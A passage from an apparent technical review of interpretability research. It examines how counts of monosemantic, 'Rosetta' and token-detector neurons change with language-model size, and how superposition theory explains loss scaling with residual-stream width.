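In vision models with up to 5 billion parameters, Dravid and colleagues found the same range of exponents when they matched neurons in image classifiers and similar models with neurons in image generators. They also showed a multimodal language model the images that most strongly activated each neuron. As model size increased, the language model classified a growing fraction of Rosetta neurons, and a shrinking fraction of other neurons, as monosemantic.

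### Code, mathematics and a JavaScript neuron

If larger models dedicate neurons to less common features, their Rosetta neurons should respond to more specialised text. Dravid and colleagues tested this by collecting the 20 passages that most strongly activated each Rosetta neuron in Pythia. They sorted the passages into five categories and compared each category's share of these passages with its share of the text overall. For example, mathematics makes up 3.2% of the tokens, so if it made up 6.4% of the top passages, it would be overrepresented twofold.

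As the models grew, code and mathematics made up more of the top passages, while general prose and conversation made up less. Random samples of 1,000 non-Rosetta neurons showed no comparable shift. Qwen2.5 gave similar results. The Pythia models were all trained on the same data, so the shift did not come from larger models seeing more code. This fits the previous section's explanation that larger models learn rarer features, and suggests that some of those features get neurons that recur in other model families.

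However, the test covers only each neuron's strongest activations, which may reveal little about its weaker ones. For example, the neuron in Pythia 70M that fired most strongly on part of a German word also responded to "prime factors".

The researchers then examined one Rosetta neuron in Pythia 6.9B more closely. A language model had labelled neurons by their top passages in the Pile. The researchers chose the Rosetta neuron with a JavaScript label that was most active on its top passages, and chose a non-Rosetta neuron from the same layer by the same rule. They then used each neuron to search for JavaScript in CodeSearchNet, a collection of functions in six programming languages. They ranked the functions by the neuron's average activation and selected the highest-ranked ones until they had about 16 million tokens, the amount of JavaScript in the collection.

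To see whether the selected code was useful, the researchers trained the largest GPT-2 model further on each selection and measured its perplexity on new JavaScript code. Lower perplexity means better predictions.

| Selection method | F1 for JavaScript | Perplexity after training |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | – | 6.73 |
| Random functions | 0.06 | 3.59 |
| Non-Rosetta neuron | 0.09 | 3.23 |
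| Rosetta neuron | 0.98 | 3.02 |
| All the JavaScript, by its labels | 1.00 | 3.01 |

The Rosetta neuron detected almost all of the JavaScript and little else. The non-Rosetta neuron did barely better than chance, because it also fired on other web code, especially PHP. This is good evidence that the Rosetta neuron closely matches a narrow feature, at least among the six languages tested. It is weak evidence about Rosetta neurons in general, since the experiment compares only two neurons in one model. The experiment also doesn't show how either neuron responds to text other than code, where it could also respond to something unrelated to JavaScript.

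### A theory of which features get their own neuron

The number of recurring neurons grows more slowly than the total number of neurons. Dravid and colleagues explain this with a model in which a network divides a limited resource among features of unequal importance, similar to the capacity budget in the toy models.

Their resource is how cleanly a single neuron represents a feature. Each feature *r* contributes a certain amount of variance to each neuron's activation. Let *W*² be its contribution to the neuron that represents it best. The isolation score compares this with everything else in the same neuron:

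$$s_r=\frac{W^2}{\sigma^2+\text{variance from all other features}}$$

The constant σ² is background noise that is always present. A score of 3 means the feature contributes three times as much variance as everything else combined. If a feature scores above 1, it contributes more than half of the neuron's variance, so no other feature can score above 1 in the same neuron. Counting features above such a threshold therefore also counts neurons.

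In the theory, the value of isolating a feature is how much reading its neuron reduces uncertainty about the feature. If the feature and the noise are both normally distributed, this reduction is ½ log(1 + *s<sub>r</sub>*), so raising *s<sub>r</sub>* helps much more when the neuron is noisy than when it is already clean. Each feature also has an importance *w<sub>r</sub>*, which reflects how common it is and how useful it is for prediction. The researchers assume that importance falls with rank as a power law, *w<sub>r</sub>* ∝ *r*<sup>−β</sup>, with β above 1 so that total importance is finite.

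The budget comes from a limit on activity. The researchers assume that the total variance of all *N* neurons grows at most in proportion to *N*, as normalisation in a network tends to ensure. A feature's score can't exceed *W*²/σ², so the scores can add up to at most some constant κ times *N*. The network's problem is then

$$\max_{s_r\ge 0}\ \sum_r w_r\log(1+s_r)\qquad\text{subject to}\qquad \sum_r s_r\le \kappa N$$

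At the optimum, a little more isolation must be worth the same for every feature that receives any. Its marginal value is *w<sub>r</sub>*/(1 + *s<sub>r</sub>*), so

$$\frac{r^{-\beta}}{1+s_r}=\lambda$$

for some constant λ. Solving for *s<sub>r</sub>* gives *r*<sup>−β</sup>/λ − 1, which falls to zero at a cutoff rank *r*<sub>0</sub> = λ<sup>−1/β</sup>. The best allocation is therefore

$$s^*(r)=\left(\frac{r_0}{r}\right)^{\beta}-1\quad\text{for } r<r_0,\qquad s^*(r)=0\quad\text{otherwise}$$

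The size of the budget determines the cutoff. If we treat rank as continuous and add up the scores, we get

$$\int_1^{r_0}s^*(r)\,dr=\frac{r_0^{\beta}-\beta r_0}{\beta-1}+1=\kappa N$$

For large networks, the *r*<sub>0</sub><sup>β</sup> term dominates, so *r*<sub>0</sub> grows in proportion to *N*<sup>1/β</sup>. Suppose a neuron recurs across models if its isolation score is above some threshold τ. Setting *s*\*(*r*) = τ shows that neurons recur up to rank *r*<sub>0</sub>(1 + τ)<sup>−1/β</sup>, which also grows in proportion to *N*<sup>1/β</sup>.

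The measured exponent α would then equal 1/β. Exponents of 0.5 to 0.7 imply a β between 2 and about 1.4, so the feature at rank 10 would be about 25 to 100 times as important as the feature at rank 100. At an exponent of 0.6 (β = 5/3), the average isolation of Rosetta neurons should grow in proportion to *N*<sup>0.4</sup>, or almost fivefold over the 50-fold range, while the average isolation of the remaining features shrinks towards zero. This divergence corresponds to polarization in the theory, and the selectivity measurements test its direction but not its size.

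Dravid and colleagues connect the threshold to matching by calculating how strongly two neurons for the same feature should correlate. If both have isolation *s* and the rest of their activity is unrelated, their correlation is *s*/(1 + *s*). A threshold above 1 therefore corresponds to a correlation above 0.5. But in their experiments, the researchers accept mutual nearest neighbours with any correlation, so the theory and the experiments may cover different sets of neurons.

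### Why the predicted share falls

In this theory, the share of dimensions with a dedicated feature falls as the network widens, whereas it stayed constant in the earlier capacity calculation, even though importance follows a power law in both.

The difference is that capacity has a maximum of 1, whereas isolation has no maximum. In this theory, the most important features keep absorbing isolation as the network grows, which leaves less of the budget for new ones. In a large network, the top feature alone takes up a fixed fraction of the whole budget, equal to

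$$\frac{1}{1+2^{-\beta}+3^{-\beta}+\cdots}$$

or about 47% at β = 5/3. Since a feature's isolation can't exceed *W*²/σ², its neuron would have to carry at least 47% of the variance of all the neurons combined, whether there are 40,000 of them or 2 million. That seems implausible for a real language model.

If we add a fixed maximum to the isolation score, the share of dedicated neurons stays constant as long as there are enough features. The most important features all reach the maximum, and the scores below them follow the same curve as before. The total isolation required is then proportional to *r*<sub>0</sub> instead of *r*<sub>0</sub><sup>β</sup>, so a budget of κ*N* makes *r*<sub>0</sub> and the number of dedicated neurons proportional to *N*. The falling share therefore depends on assuming that a neuron can become cleaner without limit. This weakens the proposed explanation for the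 measured exponents but doesn't cast doubt on the exponents themselves.

The researchers also simulated up to about 131,000 neurons, and the number of matches grew with the predicted exponents. But they set each neuron's isolation to the value the theory predicts, so the simulations show that the matching procedure can recover isolated features, not that training produces this isolation.

There is also some tension with the quantization model. Michaud and colleagues estimated from the losses of Pythia models that the frequency of useful units, or quanta, falls as a power of their rank, with an exponent of about 1.08. If β had that value, the number of Rosetta neurons would grow with an exponent of 0.92, and their share would fall by only about a quarter over a 50-fold increase in neurons. The two exponents don't describe exactly the same thing, because a quantum may involve several features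 and need not have its own neuron. Still, the fact that both theories use a power law doesn't mean they agree on its steepness.

### Does superposition persist?

In the theory, a network always represents more features than it has neurons. Dravid and colleagues give reasons for this assumption, such as the practically unlimited variety of data compared with the size of any model, but they don't measure the number of features.

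The measured power law can't confirm the assumption either, because the formula for *r*<sub>0</sub> doesn't include the number of represented features. The predicted count would be the same for a network with fewer features than neurons, provided it had more than *r*<sub>0</sub> features. The simulations support this, since the exponents hardly changed as the number of features ranged from half to 32 times the number of neurons. The results therefore show how many neurons recur, but not how densely the remaining features are packed.

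The neurons without a match could be polysemantic, as the theory supposes, or they could be dedicated to features that the other model represents differently. For example, one model might have a neuron for capitalised abbreviations and another for all other capitalised text, while a second model has a neuron for capitalised code and another for the rest. All four neurons would be easy to interpret, but none would have an exact counterpart. If larger models split broad features in more varied ways, the share of Rosetta neurons could fall without any increase in superposition.

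Duplicate neurons could have a similar effect. Gurnee and colleagues found many near-duplicates among the universal neurons of GPT-2, including 105 that respond to the beginning of a text. A one-to-one matching rule can leave many of these out, because several similar neurons in one model may have the same closest match in the other. If larger models contain more duplicates, the rule will miss more dedicated neurons in them.

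Polysemantic neurons can also recur. One possible explanation Gurnee and colleagues give for the duplicate neurons in GPT-2 is that they respond to the same common feature but to different rare ones. The rare features would barely affect a correlation measured over ordinary text. Two neurons in different models could match in the same way, so a high correlation shows that they share their main feature but doesn't rule out others.

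Dravid and colleagues describe their selectivity measures as proxies for comparing groups of neurons, and they don't claim that recurrence and monosemanticity are the same. They acknowledge that whether a neuron is monosemantic depends on how finely one divides concepts. In their example, a neuron that responds to cats and dogs might count as monosemantic if the category is mammals but polysemantic if it is species.

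### A vision model that breaks the pattern

The number of Rosetta neurons rose steadily with size in the DINOv2 family of vision models, but not in its successor, DINOv3. DINOv3's training adds a constraint that encourages the model's internal representations to keep some of the statistics they had earlier in training. Dravid and colleagues suspect that this constraint changes how features are arranged among neurons, but they did not test this by training a version without it.

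If this is right, the number of recurring neurons depends on both a model's size and how it learns. The language-model experiments used only pretrained models, which have learned to predict text but haven't had the further training that turns them into chatbots. The experiments don't show whether the same power laws hold after that training, or for models with a different training objective.

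## Other neuron measurements across model size

A neuron that recurs in two models may be a dedicated neuron, but we can't tell from its recurrence what activates it. Researchers have also examined individual neurons by asking people or a language model to describe what activates them, or by counting the tokens that do.

### Human ratings

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) rated neurons by hand in *Softmax Linear Units*, shortly before their work on toy models. They took 60 random neurons from each of five ordinary language models, the largest of which had 64 layers and about 50 billion parameters, and 60 from each of five matching models with a new activation function, SoLU. For each neuron, a rater who didn't know which model it came from spent one or two minutes reading about 20 passages that strongly activated it. The neuron counted as interpretable if a single rule or category, such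 as the word "apple" or phrases about music, explained at least 80% of its strongest activations.

| Models | Interpretable neurons, ordinary | Interpretable neurons, SoLU |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 40 layers | about 35% | about 60% |
| 64 layers | 33% | 42% |

In the ordinary models, the share of interpretable neurons hardly changed with model size, so their number must have grown about as fast as the total number of neurons. But with only 60 neurons rated per model, each percentage has a margin of error of about 12 points, which is large enough to hide a moderate trend.

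The ratings would probably have shown a decline as steep as that of the Rosetta neurons, whose share falls about fivefold as the number of neurons grows 50-fold. The models of Elhage and colleagues cover a wider range of sizes, since their number of layers alone grows 64-fold. If the share of interpretable neurons had also fallen fivefold, the raters should have found about 4 in the largest model's sample, but they found about 20. The model families differ, but this suggests that many neurons without a counterpart in another family still look interpretable.

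"Interpretable" is a weaker standard than "dedicated", because the raters saw only strong activations. Elhage and colleagues later added a note that this had made them more pessimistic about the measure. One of the three raters accepted about 20% of the ordinary models' neurons, while the other two accepted about 40%, apparently because the first was less willing to ignore weak activations.

### Features that SoLU may hide

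SoLU multiplies each activation by its softmax, a function that turns a list of numbers into positive shares that add up to 1 and gives the largest numbers most of the total:

$$\text{SoLU}(x) = x \cdot \text{softmax}(x)$$

The activations (4, 0, 0, 0) stay almost the same, while (1, 1, 1, 1) shrinks to (¼, ¼, ¼, ¼). A feature that lies along one neuron's axis therefore keeps its strength, but a feature spread over many neurons loses most of it.

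On its own, this change made models perform like ordinary models 30–50% smaller, and the loss was greater in larger models. Elhage and colleagues restored the performance by adding a normalisation step after SoLU. But normalisation rescales activations to a standard size, so if SoLU shrinks a whole list of activations tenfold, normalisation reverses this. They suspect that features in superposition survive as small activations, which normalisation then enlarges.

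To test this, one of them sorted about a thousand text examples for a neuron that seemed to respond to "left" and "right". Among weak activations, unrelated text was much more common after normalisation than before. The test was informal and unblinded, but it supports their worry that SoLU makes some features easier to read while hiding others. A higher share of interpretable neurons in a SoLU model therefore doesn't imply less superposition.

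The fall from about 60% to 42% in the largest SoLU model is about 2.5 standard errors, so it is probably not due to chance. Elhage and colleagues suggest that neurons in larger models may represent more sophisticated concepts, which a rater can't identify in two minutes. If so, quick ratings would underestimate the number of dedicated neurons in large models.

Elhage and colleagues also saw several neurons split in larger models. For example, a small model's neuron for hexadecimal numbers seemed to become separate neurons for particular hexadecimal characters in a larger model. A year later, Gurnee and colleagues proposed splitting to explain why some probe scores fell as models grew. The earlier cases support this idea, though Elhage and colleagues did not study them systematically.

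### Explanations written by GPT-4

*Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata et al., 2023) replaced the human raters with GPT-4. GPT-4 read passages that strongly activated a neuron and wrote a short explanation of what the neuron responds to. It then used only this explanation to predict the neuron's activation at each token of a text. The score is based on the correlation between the predicted and actual activations.

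Explanation scores fell as the explained model grew. OpenAI says in its announcement that the technique "works poorly for larger models", possibly because later layers are harder to explain. *Automated Interpretability*, a set of class notes by Atkinson and Feucht (2024), describes the fall with model size as steep. In GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters, just over 1,000 of the 307,200 neurons (about 0.3%) had explanations that scored at least 0.8. This is far below the share that human raters called interpretable, although the two standards are not comparable.

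A neuron can score low because it is polysemantic, because it responds to one concept that is hard to describe in a short sentence, or because GPT-4 missed a simple pattern. If larger models have more specialised neurons, their average score could be lower even if their neurons are no more polysemantic.

Bills and colleagues also searched for directions that GPT-4 could explain well. They started with a random direction in one layer, had GPT-4 explain it, adjusted the direction to fit the explanation better, and repeated the process. In layer 10, the resulting directions had an average score of 0.718, compared with 0.147 for the layer's neurons. The layer therefore contains properties that GPT-4 can describe but that don't lie along a neuron's axis. We would expect this from superposition, but also from features that are merely rotated away from the axes. Because Bills and colleagues searched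 for explainable directions, we can't tell from the result how many such properties the layer represents.

High scores are not very reliable either. In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues tested GPT-4's most confident explanations of GPT-2 XL neurons. They checked whether each neuron fired on all the text that fitted its explanation and on no other text, and whether intervening on the neuron changed how the model used the concept. The explanations had high error rates, and the interventions had little or no effect.

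More recent methods can describe several meanings for one neuron. *NeuronScope* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) uses several language-model agents to break a neuron's activations into simple components, group these by meaning, and revise each group's explanation by checking it against the neuron's actual activity. The resulting explanations predict activations significantly better than those written in one pass. Some neurons may therefore have scored poorly under the earlier method because one short explanation couldn't cover everything they respond to. But a neuron with five well-described meanings could get a high score without being dedicated to any one of them. To compare model sizes, we would need the number of meanings per neuron as well as the score.

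### Token detectors and dead neurons in OPT

*Neurons in Large Language Models* (Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis, 2023) used a stricter test that needs no explanations, and applied it to the OPT models, which range from 125 million to 66 billion parameters. These models use ReLU, so each neuron is either exactly zero or active.

They counted a neuron as a token detector if one to five tokens account for at least 95% of its activations and it fires at least 95% of the time each of those tokens appears. Most token detectors respond to variants of one word, such as "weather" and "Weather", with or without a leading space.

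Larger models had more token detectors, with 5,351 in the 66-billion-parameter model. This is good evidence that the number of dedicated neurons rises with size, at least for simple features. The test includes weak activations, which the human ratings ignored, and it applies a fixed standard instead of picking the best neuron from a larger pool. A neuron with a rare second meaning could still pass, because up to 5% of its activations can be on other tokens and the sample had only about 5 million tokens. A neuron could also pass by firing once, on a token that appeared once.

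Token detectors make up only about 0.2% of the roughly 2.4 million neurons in the 66-billion-parameter model. Some of the growth in their number comes from extra depth. Each layer of this model has detectors for at most about 1,500 tokens, but the layers mostly cover different tokens and together cover over 10,000. Similar neurons that detect three-token sequences also became more common as models grew, and the number of sequences they covered jumped at 30 billion parameters.

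A token's identity is already in the residual stream before the first layer, so the model doesn't need a neuron to compute it. Voita and colleagues found that the outputs of over 80% of token detectors point away from the tokens that activate them. These neurons therefore help remove the current token's identity from the residual stream as the model predicts the next token. Neurons for abstract concepts may not multiply at the same rate as token detectors.

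Voita and colleagues also found many "dead" neurons, which never fired in a sample of more than 20 million tokens of varied text. Dead neurons were more common in larger models and made up over 70% of the neurons in some layers of the largest model. Almost all were in the first half of the network, where the active neurons also fired less often in larger models.

They suggest that early layers handle a limited number of simple patterns, so a wide layer has enough neurons to dedicate some to individual patterns. Later layers handle far more fine-grained concepts than they have neurons, so the concepts have to share neurons. In terms of capacity theory, the number of useful features would grow more slowly than the width in early layers, but not in later ones.

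This is hard to reconcile with Pythia, where Gurnee and colleagues found the clearest signs of superposition in the first quarter of the layers. The kind of feature studied may explain some of the difference, because there are far more compound words than single tokens. Pythia also doesn't use ReLU. A ReLU neuron that is always zero receives no gradient, so it can stay dead even if the model could use it. Dead neurons are therefore not clear evidence that a layer has spare capacity.

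Some apparently dead neurons may be very selective. If a neuron fires on average once in 20 million tokens, it has about a 37% chance of not firing in a random sample of that size. Voita and colleagues acknowledge this possibility and point out that such neurons would be more examples of dedicated neurons. Excluding dead neurons also raises the feature density. If 70% of a layer's neurons are dead, the number of features per active neuron is more than three times the number per neuron.

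Only the 350-million-parameter OPT model did not follow the pattern. It had no dead neurons, and its neurons were not tied to small sets of tokens. This model normalises activations after each attention and MLP block, while the other OPT models normalise them before each block. This small design difference affected the measurements more than some large differences in size did.

In the smaller OPT models, some neurons fire only at certain positions in the text, whatever the text contains. The second layer of the 125-million-parameter model has ten of these, which together cover every position. Voita and colleagues found that such neurons were common in models below 6.7 billion parameters, but they found none in larger models, which track position less precisely. The absence of these neurons from a larger model could also depend on how long it was trained. When Voita and colleagues trained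 a 125-million-parameter model themselves, the neurons were present after 300,000 training steps but not after 150,000.

### The argument that dedicated neurons decline

In *Learning from Emergence*, Wang and colleagues propose that larger models perform better partly because they have fewer dedicated neurons. They point to the French neurons, whose removal hurts larger models less. Their later study of Pythia found that the average score of randomly chosen neurons falls as models get larger. The SoLU experiment also offers some support, because pushing features onto single neurons without the extra normalisation step made models perform as if they were 30–50% smaller, and the drop in performance was greater in larger models.

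These results are reasonable evidence that sharing neurons helps performance and that larger models depend less on any one neuron, but none of them counts dedicated neurons. The French experiment measures how much a model relies on one neuron, and the average score depends on a short list of familiar features. The performance lost by using SoLU shows that superposition is useful, but not that larger models have fewer dedicated neurons.

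Wang and colleagues also tested their idea by discouraging dedicated neurons during training. To find such neurons quickly without a list of features, they used the score described earlier, the squared distance of an activation from the neuron's mean divided by the neuron's variance.

This score depends on how rarely a neuron fires, whatever it fires on. Suppose that a neuron's activation is 1 for a fraction *p* of inputs and 0 for the rest. Its mean is *p* and its variance is *p*(1 − *p*), so when it fires, its score is

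$$\frac{(1-p)^2}{p(1-p)} = \frac{1-p}{p}$$

A neuron dedicated to French that fires on 5% of inputs scores 19. A polysemantic neuron that responds to ten unrelated features, each present in 0.1% of inputs, fires on about 1% of inputs and scores 99. A method that suppresses neurons with high scores would therefore target the polysemantic neuron first.

Wang and colleagues also prove that blocking a dedicated neuron during training makes it more monosemantic. If later layers rely on a neuron for "cat", replacing its activation with its average whenever a cat appears raises the loss. If the gradient still reaches the neuron, training then makes it respond even more strongly to cats. Their method, reverse deactivation, aims to weaken the neuron's response while training later layers to work without it. They report that it improved performance on language, image and physics-simulation tasks.

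Those experiments fine-tuned models with at most 88 million parameters. In *Learning Towards Emergence*, Wang and colleagues applied a revised method while pretraining Pythia models of 70 million, 410 million and 2.8 billion parameters. Scores rose on some benchmarks but fell on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions. On MMLU, a test of academic knowledge, the models did little better than guessing, so small differences in those scores are weak evidence of any effect.

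The larger problem is that this method acts on the outputs of whole transformer blocks, not on the neurons inside the MLP layers. Those outputs belong to the residual stream, which has no privileged axes. Suppressing rare, large values in them might help training for reasons unrelated to dedicated neurons. Wang and colleagues used dropout as a control, which switches off random units during training. Outperforming dropout would show that the choice of units matters, but not that the chosen units represented single features.

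Other researchers have reported benefits from increasing monosemanticity instead. Yan and colleagues found that direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers, increased monosemanticity as measured by how little a model's features are correlated with each other. When they added a penalty on these correlations, the models learned to distinguish better from worse answers by a wider margin on three datasets. They conclude that training should encourage monosemanticity. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues trained models whose weights were mostly zero and found that larger ones offered a better trade-off between capability and interpretability. This also suggests that better performance doesn't require less interpretable neurons.

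Wang et al. and Yan et al. used different tasks and definitions, so their results don't directly contradict each other. But if both interventions can improve a model, the improvement isn't evidence of whether dedicated neurons become fewer as models grow. I think the evidence for the decline thesis shows that each dedicated neuron has a smaller effect, and perhaps that dedicated neurons make up a smaller share of the total, but not that there are fewer of them.

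### How the average can fall while the number rises

Suppose that a model has *N* neurons, of which *D* are dedicated. If dedicated neurons have an average score of *H* on some test and the others have a lower average *L*, the average for the whole model is

$$L + (H-L)\,\frac{D}{N}$$

If *H* and *L* stay the same, this average falls whenever *D* grows more slowly than *N*. The table below uses the neuron counts of Pythia 70M and Pythia 6.9B, but the other numbers are invented. In this example, 10% of the smaller model's neurons are dedicated, and the number of dedicated neurons grows in proportion to *N*<sup>0.6</sup>, roughly as the number of Rosetta neurons does. Dedicated neurons score 0.8 and others score 0.1.

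| | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 12,288 | 524,288 |
| Dedicated neurons | about 1,230 | about 11,700 |
| Dedicated share of all neurons | 10% | 2.2% |
| Average score | 0.17 | 0.12 |
| Expected dedicated neurons in a random 1,000 | 100 | 22 |

The larger model has almost ten times as many dedicated neurons in total, but they make up a smaller share of its neurons, so a sample of 1,000 neurons from each model will suggest that they have become rarer. The best neurons can also become more selective at the same time, as Dravid and colleagues report for Rosetta neurons, without raising average selectivity if they are a small enough share of the total.

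The average could also fall for other reasons. If dedicated neurons in larger models represent concepts that are harder to describe, *H* falls even if their share stays the same. If the remaining neurons each take on more features, *L* may fall. These cases can't be told apart from the average alone, so it would be more useful to count how many neurons pass a fixed threshold at each model size. OpenAI counted the GPT-2 XL neurons with scores of at least 0.8. The same count for the smaller GPT-2 models would show whether the number of well-explained neurons rises while the average falls.

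## Overlap between feature directions, and loss, as the residual stream widens

Researchers can study the residual stream by measuring the angles between feature directions. Neuron counts are of little use there, because the stream's coordinates have no special meaning. Two feature directions typically overlap less in a wider stream, so each active feature causes a smaller error when another is read. A group at MIT has proposed that this explains part of why language models improve as they grow.

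### How overlap shrinks with width

Take one direction of length one, *u*, and draw another, *v*, at random. If we choose the axes so that *u* lies along the first one, the dot product *u*·*v* is just the first coordinate of *v*. The squares of the *m* coordinates of *v* add up to 1, and none of them tends to be larger than the others, so each averages 1/*m*:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(u\cdot v)^2\big]=\frac{1}{m}$$

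The typical (root-mean-square) overlap is therefore 1/√*m*. Now suppose that 50 other features are active, each with a strength of 1. The interference in a feature's reading is the sum of its overlaps with those 50. Random overlaps are positive as often as negative, so they partly cancel, and the variance of the sum is 50/*m*. The widths below are those of Pythia 70M and Pythia 6.9B:

| | *m* = 512 | *m* = 4,096 |
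|---|---|---|
| Typical overlap between two directions | 0.044 | 0.016 |
| Variance of the interference from 50 active features | 0.10 | 0.012 |
| Typical size of that interference | 0.31 | 0.11 |

This calculation does not depend on how many features the model represents. Suppose the narrower model represents 10 features per dimension, or 5,120 in total, and the wider model represents 20 per dimension, or 81,920. If 50 features are active in each, the variance of the interference is still eight times smaller in the wider model. The wider model has 16 times as many features that could give a false reading. But if we treat the interference as normally distributed, the largest false reading among the inactive features is about 1.2 in the narrower model, large enough to look like an active feature, and about 0.5 in the wider one. A wider model can therefore hold more features per dimension and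 still have less interference.

This depends on how many features are active at once. If each of *n* features is active with the same probability *p*, the variance of the interference is about *pn*/*m*, or *p* times the number of features per dimension. Doubling the number of features per dimension then doubles the variance at any width. The wider model above would have 800 active features instead of 50, and its interference would have a variance of about 0.20, twice that of the narrower model. Its variance would be lower than the narrower model's only if fewer than 400 features were active at once, so the added features would have to be active less often than the existing ones.

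Feature directions in trained models aren't random, but when features far outnumber dimensions, their mean squared overlap can't be much smaller than that of random directions. By the classical bound given earlier, it is at least about 0.9/*m* at 10 features per dimension. It can also be larger than for random directions. For example, it would be about 2/*m* if all the directions lay in a subspace with half of the dimensions.

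### Weight decay and the two regimes of the toy model

Smaller overlaps should reduce a network's errors, but only if overlap causes them. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (Yizhou Liu, Ziming Liu and Jeff Gore, NeurIPS 2025) examines this in the toy model of Elhage and colleagues, with features that occur at different frequencies.

To vary superposition separately from width, the researchers used weight decay, a common training setting that shrinks every weight slightly at each step. A feature then keeps its direction only if training keeps strengthening it, and rare features provide little training signal. With enough weight decay, the network represents roughly the *m* most common features at right angles and drops the rest. With negative weight decay, which makes weights grow, every feature keeps a direction, so the directions have to overlap. The researchers call these cases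 weak and strong superposition.

In the weak case, the loss comes from the features that the network drops. Let *p<sub>i</sub>* be the frequency of the *i*th most common feature. Each time a dropped feature is active, the network outputs almost nothing for it, and the error is the square of its strength. The loss is therefore proportional to the total frequency of the dropped features. If *p<sub>i</sub>* is proportional to *i*<sup>−α</sup> with α above 1,

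$$L_{\text{weak}}\;\propto\;\sum_{i>m}p_i\;\propto\;\int_m^{\infty} i^{-\alpha}\,di\;=\;\frac{m^{-(\alpha-1)}}{\alpha-1}$$

The loss follows a power law in the width, with an exponent, α − 1, that depends on the data. Doubling the width halves the loss if α is 2, but reduces it by only 29% if α is 1.5. If frequencies fall exponentially with rank, the loss also falls exponentially and there is no power law. The quantization model relies on the same reasoning.

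In the strong case, every feature has a direction with a length of about 1, and the loss comes from interference. When feature *j* is active with strength *f<sub>j</sub>*, it adds *f<sub>j</sub>*(*w<sub>i</sub>*·*w<sub>j</sub>*) to the reading of feature *i*. If we again assume that contributions from different features are as likely to cancel as to reinforce each other, and that the directions are spread evenly, the expected squared error is

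$$\sum_{j\ne i}p_j\,\langle f^2\rangle\,(w_i\cdot w_j)^2\;\approx\;\frac{\langle f^2\rangle}{m}\sum_j p_j$$

where ⟨*f*²⟩ is the average squared strength of an active feature. The frequencies now matter only through their sum, which is the average number of features active at once. The error should therefore fall as 1/*m* whether frequencies follow a power law or some other curve. The bias and the ReLU remove part of the interference, which changes the size of the error but leaves it roughly proportional to 1/*m*. In the simulations, frequencies that declined exponentially, linearly or as a power law all gave a loss close to this prediction under strong superposition.

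The prediction fails when frequencies are very unequal, because common features then get more room and the directions are no longer evenly spread. Shi and colleagues describe the exponent as then approaching 2(α − 1), so at α = 2 the loss would fall as 1/*m*² instead of 1/*m*. Liu, Liu and Gore suggest in their conference slides that the loss might then come mainly from features less common than the one ranked about *m*²/2. Summing *i*<sup>−α</sup> beyond that rank gives the exponent 2(α − 1), but they mark the formula with a question mark. *The Model Shape Behind Scaling Laws* (2026) also states that the inverse-width result requires sufficiently balanced frequencies.

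*Superposition unifies power-law training dynamics* (2026) reports that, in another toy model, loss at the end of training fell with an exponent of 1.30 ± 0.01 as the width grew from 32 to 512. The paper presents this as roughly inverse scaling, but over that 16-fold range an exponent of 1.30 reduces the loss 37-fold, while an exponent of 1 would reduce it 16-fold. The proportionality to 1/*m* therefore seems to be approximate and to depend on the set-up.

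### The test on language models

To compare the theory with language models, Liu, Liu and Gore treated tokens as the features, a choice they call a "naive mapping" in their slides. The language-model head, which scores possible next tokens, is a matrix whose rows are the tokens' unembeddings. It corresponds to the matrix in the toy model that has one direction for each feature.

*Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* examines the output heads of models from the OPT, GPT-2, Qwen and Pythia families. Each row of a head corresponds to a token. The row's length indicates whether the model represents that token, and the overlaps between rows indicate how much the tokens interfere. From these measurements, the paper concludes that the models are in the strong-superposition regime. It also fits a power law in the width to the loss on text from WikiText, C4, the Pile and BookCorpus, and reports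 an exponent of 0.91 ± 0.04, close to the predicted value of 1. With this exponent, the part of the loss that depends on width falls 6.6-fold as the width grows from 512 to 4,096, compared with 8-fold for exact inverse scaling.

If tokens are the features, this result does distinguish between the two regimes. A token's frequency is roughly inversely proportional to its rank, so α is about 1. Suppose a model has a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and represents only the most frequent ones, one per dimension. The tokens it drops would make up about 40% of ordinary text at a width of 512 and 22% at 4,096, so the loss from dropped tokens would fall by less than half, but the observed decline is much steeper.

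However, larger models in these families are usually deeper as well as wider, so a fit to width alone includes the benefits of depth in the exponent for width. When Liu, Liu and Gore gave width and depth separate terms, they found exponents of 0.98 for width and 1.15 for depth. They also checked their result against the Chinchilla models, which DeepMind trained to study how loss depends on model size and data. The number of parameters in those models grows roughly as *m*<sup>2.52</sup>, where *m* is the width, and part of the loss falls as the number of parameters to the power −0.34. That part of the loss therefore falls with width with an exponent of about 2.52 × 0.34 = 0.86, but this figure also includes the effect of depth.

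These exponents are sensitive to the floor, the loss that would remain in an infinitely large model. For example, if the true loss is 2 + 512/*m*, it is 3 at a width of 512 and 2.125 at 4,096. Estimating the floor at 1.9 instead of 2 would give an exponent of 0.76 from these two losses, and estimating it at 2.05 would give 1.22. The floor itself comes from the same kind of fit, so a small error in it can change the exponent by more than the reported margin.

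Liu and Gore (2026), in *Neural Scaling Universality*, extended the idea by dividing the loss above the floor *L*<sub>0</sub> into separate terms for width *m*, depth ℓ and training time τ:

$$L-L_0 \;=\; c_m\,m^{-1} \;+\; c_\ell\,\ell^{-1} \;+\; c_\tau\,\tau^{-1/3}$$

They argue that the exponents stay the same across a wide range of data and transformer designs, and that these choices affect only the coefficients. They attribute the width term to superposition, the depth term to layers averaging out each other's errors, and the time term to the softmax at the model's output.

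For Pythia, Yizhou Liu and Jeff Gore first estimated the loss that each model would reach with unlimited training. They then fixed the width and depth exponents at 1 and fitted the width coefficient, the depth coefficient and the floor to the six largest models. Six data points are few for three unknowns, and Liu and Gore acknowledge that the Pythia results are less conclusive for width and depth than for training time. They consider the Chinchilla data better evidence because it covers more models with a wider range of shapes. Liu and Gore also co-wrote the earlier paper and the two other toy-model studies discussed here, so most of the support for the inverse-width law comes from one group.

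### From representing some features to representing all of them

In the 2025 paper, the researchers set the amount of superposition through weight decay. Guo, Liu and Gore (2026), in *Emergent Phases of Superposition*, instead let training determine how many features the network represents at each width. Their main example is a toy model with 10,000 equally important and equally frequent features, of which 50 are active on average.

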